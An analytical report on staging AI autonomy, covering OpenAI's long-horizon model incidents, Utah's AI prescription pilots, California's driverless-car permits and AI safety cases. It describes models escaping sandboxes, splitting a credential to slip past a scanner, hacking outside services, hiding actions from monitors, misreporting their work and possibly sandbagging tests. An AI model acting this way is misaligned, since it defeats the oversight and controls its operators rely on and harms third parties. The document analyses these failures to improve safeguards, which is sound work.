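GitLab's most unusual advice is that once an agent meets its threshold, the question at regular reviews becomes why its autonomy hasn't widened, instead of whether it should. This is useful for correcting managers who withhold autonomy because they fear blame, but it depends on a sound threshold. If the threshold is an acceptance rate, an agent can meet it because reviewers approve everything, and GitLab itself warns that such oversight is worse than none. A 99.9% acceptance rate would also allow one bad refund in 1,000, which is above the break-even rate. For the refund agent, GitLab's approach makes sense only after the agent has passed a complete gate, and only for the permission that gate covers.

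### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI has reduced and then restored a model's autonomy inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave employees limited, monitored access to the model, then paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

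In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user told it to post results only to the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then submitted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

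In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look harmless by itself, so a check on single actions would have missed what the model was doing.

Earlier models had usually given up when they met a barrier, so their record was weak evidence that the sandbox worked. The tests also covered shorter tasks, which gave a model fewer chances to keep trying.

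OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

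This is weaker evidence than the refund gate would require. OpenAI does not report the number of replays or the catch rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior. Some of the incidents rated "low severity" were near misses. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. But access to the model stayed limited and monitored, so OpenAI needed less evidence than it would have for a public release.

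### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover every task in which a model used tools.

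This failure happened at the stage that was supposed to be harmless. AISI had a similar failure when agents in its cyber tests acted against real people and organizations. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that later investigations found OpenAI agents had used similar methods on United Nations and Australian government systems. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

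After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards. This is staged deployment applied to training, where the stages are based on the size of the run instead of the agent's permissions.

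OpenAI also replayed the recorded attack with its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test, because the people who built the monitor had already studied the attack.

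On September 20, a different model in training used a network configuration error to reach a public chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. The run stopped only about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The speed of a demotion therefore depends on how quickly a person or system acts on the trigger, and the refund agent would pay about 35 more refunds during a delay of that length.

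OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the second pause in three months. It resumed training on October 1 with narrower access. The models now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave limited access to the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages through a processor's cache. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws.

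Outside reviewers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research also reported on October 22 that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI says it will restore internet access once its safeguards justify it, but it has not publicly explained what would meet that standard.

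### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

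The model had improved in other ways, including being less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence is valuable in an agent that works alone, but it also gives the agent more opportunities to go beyond its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed a gate based on average task success because of the same persistence that made it less safe. OpenAI's decision was more like checking the model against a list of failures that block deployment, though Jain's "bar" is a judgment rather than a published number.

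The decision also shows why passing one stage isn't enough to justify the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before each move: research in sandboxes, practical use by employees and release to the public. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave well. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behavior and on controls in the product. Evidence that a sandbox can contain a model is therefore of little use once the model leaves it, so the review before release needs a different kind of evidence.

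### Objections to staging

A sequence of stages can create pressure to reach the last one. Managers may budget for the savings from sampled review before the agent has earned it, and GitLab's reversal means that keeping an agent at its current stage has to be justified. Stopping is also expensive. OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Thresholds are under pressure too, because people who revise one while a model is approaching it know what result each version would give. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety framework just after it found that the coming Astra model might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capabilities. That doesn't show that OpenAI loosened its rules, and it tightened several controls at the same time.

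A firm without stages faces the same commercial pressure, though, and has to make one larger decision with less evidence. Putting an expiry date on an agent's permission also helps, because the permission then ends unless somebody renews it. A gate can hold under commercial pressure. For example, OpenAI canceled the GPT-6.1 Astra launch just before its own developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a competing model. This is a single case, and OpenAI set the bar and judged the result itself, so it is better evidence that a gate can work than that gates usually do.

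Developers can also optimize for a gate if they know what it measures. Under Khan and Kumar's metric, a coding agent could raise its score by running a trivial check after every edit. A milder version of this criticism applies to OpenAI's replay, which tested the new safeguards on the incidents that had prompted them. OpenAI says that improving on tests built from real incidents also led to safer behavior in actual use, but gives no figures.

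The developer needs to know what counts as a failure, so the firm can publish the metric and threshold but keep the test cases private, replace them regularly and draw some from new claims. The refund gate also counts wrong refusals and referrals as well as bad refunds, which makes it harder for a model to pass by refusing or referring too many claims. These measures don't help against a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test, so the firm still needs to review randomly chosen cases after promotion.

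The most serious objection to staging is that it assumes early failures will be small enough to learn from, and some harms have no small version. A $50 refund is a small version of a $5,000 one, but even a brief escape onto the internet can give an agent enough time to break into another company. Smaller training runs have a related weakness, because a less capable or less persistent model may never attempt what the full-sized one will do. OpenAI's earlier models did not try to get out of the sandbox, but a later one spent an hour looking for a way out.

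For harms like these, the first gate has to come before the trial. OpenAI now does this by removing live internet access from training and testing the barrier with attacks. The number of holes its agents found suggests that such a barrier needs continual testing. The refund firm can do the same on a smaller scale by using fake money to test whether the payment system blocks limit changes before the agent handles any real claims.

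## Two public schemes with numerical thresholds

Utah lets a few companies use AI to renew prescriptions, and California licenses driverless cars. Both states increase autonomy in stages and have published numerical thresholds for advancing through some of those stages, so we can calculate what meeting a threshold would prove.

### Utah's phases for prescription renewals

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive particular state rules for one company so that it can test a product under supervision. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company. Doctronic's AI asks patients about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, then either recommends renewing an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not prescribe a new drug, change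 a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A later agreement with Legion Health covers only maintenance drugs for mental health, such as antidepressants. Legion's AI must hand the case to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. The table draws on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* and on the same office's summary of the Legion agreement. All the parties signed the Doctronic agreement, although it is titled a draft.

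| Phase | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physicians review every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients, no numerical pass mark | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| 2. Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no numerical pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| 3. Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

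Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician. It doesn't give a required level for any of these measures.

Sources differ on what the 250 refers to. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* relayed a Politico report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement signed three months earlier specifies the first 250 patients, with no division by class. The state has since changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions. The office must still approve the move to phase two.

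The new rule is much stricter for uncommon drugs. If blood thinners made up 3% of requests, physicians would have checked only about eight such renewals under the old rule before the AI began issuing them alone. Eight cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 31%, while 250 error-free cases lower that limit to 1.2%. If the groups are the nine drug classes listed in the agreement, Doctronic needs 2,250 prescriptions before every group can leave phase one.

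### The first five months of results

Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives these figures:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%.
- The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it in 91% of cases.
- Either the first physician or a second one agreed in 97% of cases.
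- Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number of cases. The 95% interval would be about 84% to 96% if the 91% came from 100 recommendations, and about 87% to 94% if it came from 250. In both cases, the whole interval for Doctronic's first-reviewer agreement is below the 98% that Legion needs.

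The 97% is a more lenient measure because a second physician could overrule the first physician's request for more information, but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had approved. If two physicians each independently approved 80% of an AI's recommendations, 96% of the recommendations would be approved by at least one of them. Requiring both physicians to approve would give Doctronic a score of at most 91%.

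The score also depends on whether escalations count. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals and 69% of the escalations, or about 85% of all its decisions. Whoever sets an agreement threshold therefore has to state which decisions it covers. If it leaves out escalations, a company can raise its score by escalating any renewal that a physician might dispute.

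Before the pilot, Doctronic had obtained a higher figure in a company study, which it cited in its proposal to the state. In 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Matching a treatment plan and approving a renewal are different measures, so the lower figure in the pilot doesn't necessarily mean the AI got worse. But the earlier figure was a poor guide to how often physicians would approve renewals.

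One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. Those cases are about 9% of the total, so approving them all would raise the renewal rate from 72% to about 81%. The state could infer little about these additional renewals from the existing 91%, because they are the cases the AI had found most doubtful. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

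### What Legion's thresholds can detect

Agreement of over 98% on 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, since five would be exactly 2%. Agreement of over 99% on 1,000 requests allows at most nine. The table shows how likely a system is to pass if its true rate of disagreement with physicians is constant and cases are independent.

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
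|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | almost never | almost never |

The first gate is weak. A system with four disagreements in 250 could have a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight. If Legion could retry a failed gate with a new batch of 250, the system with the 3% rate would have a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. It isn't clear from the state's summary whether retries are possible, but the office says that clinical pilots in general don't advance if they miss a benchmark.

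The second gate is much better at detecting a poor system, but patients can receive the system's prescriptions before physicians review them. At a disagreement rate of 3%, the tenth disagreement would come after about 333 requests on average. The system could no longer pass after that, so there would be no reason to let it continue through all 1,000.

A system needs a true disagreement rate of about 0.5% to be fairly sure of passing both gates. That may be impossible if physicians disagree with each other more often than that. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians agree on only 91% of renewals, even an AI as good as either of them would almost certainly fail Legion's first gate. Physicians may agree more often on Legion's narrower list of drugs,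 but the state can't tell whether 98% is a sensible target until it measures how often they do.

Reviewers who approve by habit also make a high threshold easier to pass. If physicians noticed only 40% of errors, an AI that made an error in 5% of cases would have a disagreement rate of 2% and pass the first gate 44% of the time.

### Agreement and safety

An agreement rate counts a disagreement over one more blood test the same as a disagreement over a renewal that could kill someone. The state has partly addressed this by having Doctronic rate the risk of each disagreement on a published scale. After about three months, the reported ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

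A short record without serious incidents can't rule out a serious risk. If all 1,250 cases in Legion's first two phases passed without serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 0.24%, or 24 patients in every 10,000 renewals. That bound is too low for an AI working alone, because physicians can stop a harmful renewal in the first 250 cases. The 1,000 cases in phase two alone give a bound of 0.30%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without serious harm, and somebody would have to follow the patients long enough to notice any.

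A physician and an AI can also agree on the wrong answer because both lack a relevant fact. Doctronic's AI relies partly on records from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs a patient has received. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what those records may leave out, such as recent laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease or bipolar disorder, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the reviewing physician sees only what the AI has gathered, reviewing more cases will not reveal the missing information.

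The memorandum replies that many ordinary renewals depend on equally limited information. A covering physician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results, and Utah pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills from the pharmacy's own records. It also estimates that failure to take medicines contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so delaying a useful system could cause harm too. But it acknowledges that a full medical record helps most with long-term conditions, which Doctronic's pilot covers. The office also says it does not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

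The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their full records or book a free video appointment but letting them decline both, partly because the drug list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also proposes requiring current laboratory results for several blood thinners and a recent blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. The list therefore still includes drugs for which missing records could matter.

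A better measure would compare the AI's decision with one from a physician who has the full record and has not seen the AI's answer. It would also follow patients afterwards, since an unsuitable renewal may do no visible harm for months. Comparing their outcomes with those from ordinary renewals would show whether the AI is safer, which an agreement rate can't do.

Ordinary requests also don't test how the system responds to a patient who tries to deceive it. The office says an outside team found potential weaknesses under hostile use, although it judges that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely.

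### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of April 20, 2026, it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The five-month results do not resolve that concern, because they measure whether physicians accepted the renewals, not what happened to the patients.

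The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians approved every renewal in phase one, that medical professionals had examined the proposal before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. It also invited the board to look at the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

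Physician approval is a good reason to let phase one continue, provided the physicians review carefully. It doesn't show that phase two would be safe, because the AI would then issue renewals before a physician sees them. The power to cancel if Doctronic misses its benchmarks is harder to use because the signed agreement gives no numbers for them.

The board's criticism led the state to set up a joint working group with the board and remove butalbital and the heart drug flecainide from Doctronic's list. The memorandum also proposed asking patients on blood thinners extra questions about bleeding and sending any positive answer to a physician. Removing a dangerous drug makes more sense than demanding a longer trial for it, because even after thousands of renewals without a fatal error, the upper bound on the probability of one would still be worrying.

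The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Under that cap, a company deciding how much review to pay for would take almost none of the harm to patients into account. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. Its current rules bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require malpractice insurance or self-insurance.

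As of August 2026, Doctronic was still in phase one. For phase two, the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, although Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of 10% of cases. The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026. It does not renew automatically, so the office has to decide whether to extend it.

### Utah's newer pilots

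In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. One of them, from August AI, also renews prescriptions. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that this pilot applies lessons from the earlier one by using outside evaluators, better links to medical records and a formula for deciding which drugs carry more risk.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI can start a new treatment. It examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), prescriptions are reviewed beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400. After that, at least 10% of prescriptions are checked each month. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees these reviews. The board had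 no such role when Doctronic launched.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the two conditions of Nolla's gate. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and needs a physician immediately. A missed hard stop works like the blocking failures in the refund agent's gate.

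The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, although Nolla's AI starts treatments instead of continuing them. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate could be about 10%. That may be tolerable for acne creams, whose likely side effects include redness and dryness. The state says it asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

The strength of the second condition depends on how many hard stops the trial includes. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one, an AI that misses 20% of hard stops has an 11% chance of catching all ten. Catching all ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The company could test the AI on invented patients before it treats real ones. If the AI correctly stopped in 59 out of 59 cases, the upper bound would fall to about 5%, provided the invented cases were as difficult as real ones.

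The tools in all of these pilots could change after approval. According to TechTarget, Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns that a company may significantly alter a tool after an organization adopts it, without the same scrutiny as before. Each of Utah's agreements covers one described product, but the pass marks also need an expiry rule like the one for the refund gate.

### Driverless cars and the 275-million-mile calculation

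The human failure rate is well measured for driving, but not for prescription renewals. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND took the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher.

The upper bound for a record without failures gives the answer:

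3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars did have some fatal crashes, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe before the public began using them.

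Testing for more common outcomes takes far less driving. At their rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes of any kind, at 190 per 100 million miles, it gives 1.6 million miles without a crash.

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven enough miles for researchers to study injuries. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), used data up to January 2025 to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the cities where Waymo operated. It estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. The 95% interval runs from 39% to 99%, so the size of the reduction is uncertain, but even the low end is a large improvement.

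Waymo's own researchers wrote the paper, and its result depends on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers fail to report. The result applies to the roads and conditions where Waymo operated. Waymo also changed its software over those miles, so the record covers a series of versions rather than the current one.

Fatal crashes are still too rare for a similar comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would lead to only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, with a 54% chance of none. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion.

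Waymo collected most of this evidence by running a public service, after regulators had allowed it to remove the driver. The mileage is good evidence for expanding that service, but it could not have supported the decision to start it.

### California's permits

California divides that decision into stages. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a human safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy its cars to the public. A separate regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company can carry paying passengers.

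Under rules that the DMV proposed in April 2025, a company would need at least 50,000 miles of testing before moving from one permit to the next. For heavy trucks, the minimum would be 500,000 miles.

Even with no crashes, 50,000 miles would provide very little evidence of safety. The upper bound on the crash rate would be one in about 17,000 miles, compared with one reported crash in 526,000 miles for the human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. A car that crashed about 30 times as often as a person could still have a clean record. At the human rate, 50,000 miles would produce an average of 0.0005 deaths, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from seeing none.

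The minimum still excludes companies with hardly any experience and gives engineers time to find common faults, such as trouble with a particular type of junction. But the DMV has to judge the risk of serious crashes from other evidence, including how the company tests rare situations and what the car does when something goes wrong.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misjudged the collision and did not detect that she was underneath.

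Cruise's cars had by then driven about five million miles without a driver. Less than two months earlier, the Public Utilities Commission had allowed the company to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In a recall report to the federal safety regulator, Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

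At those rates, the chance of driving five million miles without such a crash is between 61% and 95%, so the earlier record was weak evidence that the fault did not exist. Driving more miles would have been a slow way to find the fault. A simulation could have repeatedly placed a person under the car and tested whether the car stayed still, but someone would first have had to think of that situation.

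The crash also exposed a problem with Cruise's reporting to regulators, which no amount of driving could have measured. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had initially shown officials video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise disputed that account, but later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

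A regulator that relies on a company's data needs to know whether the company will report its failures. Five million miles of reports could not show this, because the company had the most reason to withhold information after a serious crash.

### How the two schemes compare

| | Utah's prescription pilots | California's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 250 requests, then 1,000, for Legion | 50,000 test miles before each further permit, in the 2025 proposal |
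| Severity | Agreement rates, plus risk ratings for Doctronic and hard stops for Nolla | Reports of individual collisions |
| Independence of the data | Mostly company reports, with state audits and a growing role for outside evaluators | Mostly company reports, but police and other road users may also have evidence |
| Power to revoke | The office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason | The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk |

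Neither sample is large enough to show that serious harm is rare. Legion's 1,250 requests test the measure that its gate uses, and the second threshold would reliably stop a system with a disagreement rate of 2% or more. California's mileage is not directly tied to a crash rate that the state would accept. But a physician's disagreement indicates only possible harm, unlike a crash.

The cases within each sample are also not fully independent. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return for a second or third prescription almost immediately. If the AI makes an error about one patient's kidney disease, it could repeat that error for each of the patient's drugs, so 250 prescriptions that include repeat patients provide less evidence than 250 prescriptions for different patients. Similarly, 50,000 miles on the same few streets test fewer situations than 50,000 miles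 across a city.

Utah's scheme depends more on honest reporting. A car crash is hard for a company to hide because it leaves a damaged vehicle and often a police report or a witness. A patient harmed by an unsuitable renewal may blame the illness, and a new doctor may never learn that an AI renewed the drug. The five-month figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, so the state's decision to begin an independent review was an important improvement. The evaluators would learn most by choosing the cases themselves and checking them against full medical records.

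Both states can withdraw permission without waiting for a statistically convincing number of failures, but withdrawal would stop harm more slowly in Utah. When the DMV suspends a permit, the company has to take its driverless cars off the road. If Utah ended a renewal pilot, patients could still have up to 90 days of pills at home, so the company would also have to trace and contact anyone whose renewal might be unsafe.

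## Safety cases for autonomy

Utah and California both extended autonomy when the records were too small to show that serious harm is rare. Their decisions therefore rested partly on other evidence, such as a restricted list of drugs or tests of how a car handles unusual situations. A *safety case* combines all the evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

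### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "the refund agent cannot pay more than $1,000 on one order". The *evidence* might include test results, a design document or a log of incidents. The *argument* explains why that evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail, such as the possibility that the agent splits a large refund into several payments. The firm then has to answer the defeater, change the system or openly accept the remaining doubt.

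Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that North Sea operators submit safety cases to a regulator. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments around the same time. It expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally end with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

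*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example of a safety case for a company called RobotCorp and its coding agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Showing this from experience alone would take about 30,000 three-month deployments without such harm, or 7,500 years with one agent. The claim also covers any updates during the three months, which nobody can test yet. Most of the support therefore has to come from controls around the agent. RobotCorp has not finished building those controls, so the safety case supports only funding more work, not deploying the agent.

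### Arguments from inability

The simplest argument for giving an agent more autonomy is that it is unable to cause the harm in question. Google DeepMind published a case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It then tested for both abilities, since a model that lacked either could not cause severe harm in this way.

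Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked such stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that the same was true in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately underperformed, or specified which tools and memory it would have once deployed. Failing to elicit a model's full ability undermines any inability argument, because a failed attempt is evidence only about the conditions of the test.

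The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither involved deception. Better stealth tests would not fix this part of DeepMind's case, because a model that couldn't hide anything might still cause a similar accident.

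Inability can also be temporary. Developers are working to make models understand their situation better because this makes them more useful, but a safety case based on inability relies partly on models lacking that understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want such a case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

A claim that an agent can't do something is stronger if it depends on the agent's permissions instead of its skill. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims based on capability from claims that hold only under specific constraints. If the refund agent has no credential that can change its payment limit, a smarter model in the same harness won't have one either. The firm then has to show that the agent can't obtain such a credential, which is easier to check than the limits of a model's abilities.

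### Arguments from safeguards

Another argument is that safeguards would stop the agent even if it tried to do harm. An ordinary trial is weak evidence for this because an agent that behaves well rarely tests the safeguards. After 6,000 correct refunds, the firm still has to submit a forged order number to find out how its payment system would handle one.

Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if they share a weakness. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of bad refunds. If they fail independently, 1 in 10,000 bad refunds gets past both. But if both rely on the same order record, and fraudsters have corrupted that record in 0.5% of bad refunds, at least 1 in 200 gets through. Testing each check separately would show a 1% miss rate in both cases, so the firm has to send the same bad refunds through both checks to measure how many get past both.

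DeepMind's case relied partly on human oversight, on the grounds that ordinary supervision has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that AI systems act faster than employees, make the same mistake in many places at once and can produce more than people have time to check. A safeguard's record with people is therefore limited evidence of how well it will work with agents.

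### Arguments from reliability

The firm can also argue from the agent's record and design that it will rarely cause harm even when it has the chance. Trial evidence bears most directly on this argument, but a small or unrepresentative sample weakens the argument. After OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, the company concluded that evaluations should match real use in both the mix and the length of tasks.

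Even a mostly clean record can also rule out the argument that an agent will not try to escape. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If that rate held elsewhere, there would be an even chance of at least one attempt within 46 runs. A company running thousands of agents would therefore have to argue that escape attempts will fail, which requires evidence about the sandbox instead of the model.

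### How other evidence reduces the number of clean cases

Evidence from outside the trial can greatly reduce the number of clean cases the refund firm needs. If a bad decision by the agent costs L on average, the break-even rule and the rule of three together give the number of clean cases needed to drop a $5 review:

n = 3L / 5.

Each row below adds one safeguard to those above it:

| Evidence the firm accepts | Average loss from a bad decision (L) | Clean cases needed |
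|---|---|---|
| The trial record only | $10,000 | 6,000 |
| The payment system rejects more than $1,000 on one order | $1,000 | 600 |
| An automatic comparison with order records blocks half of bad refunds | $500 | 300 |
| The firm can cancel store credit when it finds a mistake | $460 | 276 |

The payment limit has by far the largest effect and is also the easiest to verify. An engineer can read a rule that rejects any amount above $1,000 and test it in an afternoon. The agent itself needs a statistical trial because nobody can confirm from a language model's weights that it will never approve a false claim.

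Reversibility helps little here because the firm can cancel a credit only after finding the mistake. Reviewers who check a 10% sample and catch 80% of the bad refunds in it will find only 8% of the total. To benefit more, the firm would need another way to find bad refunds before customers spend the credit.

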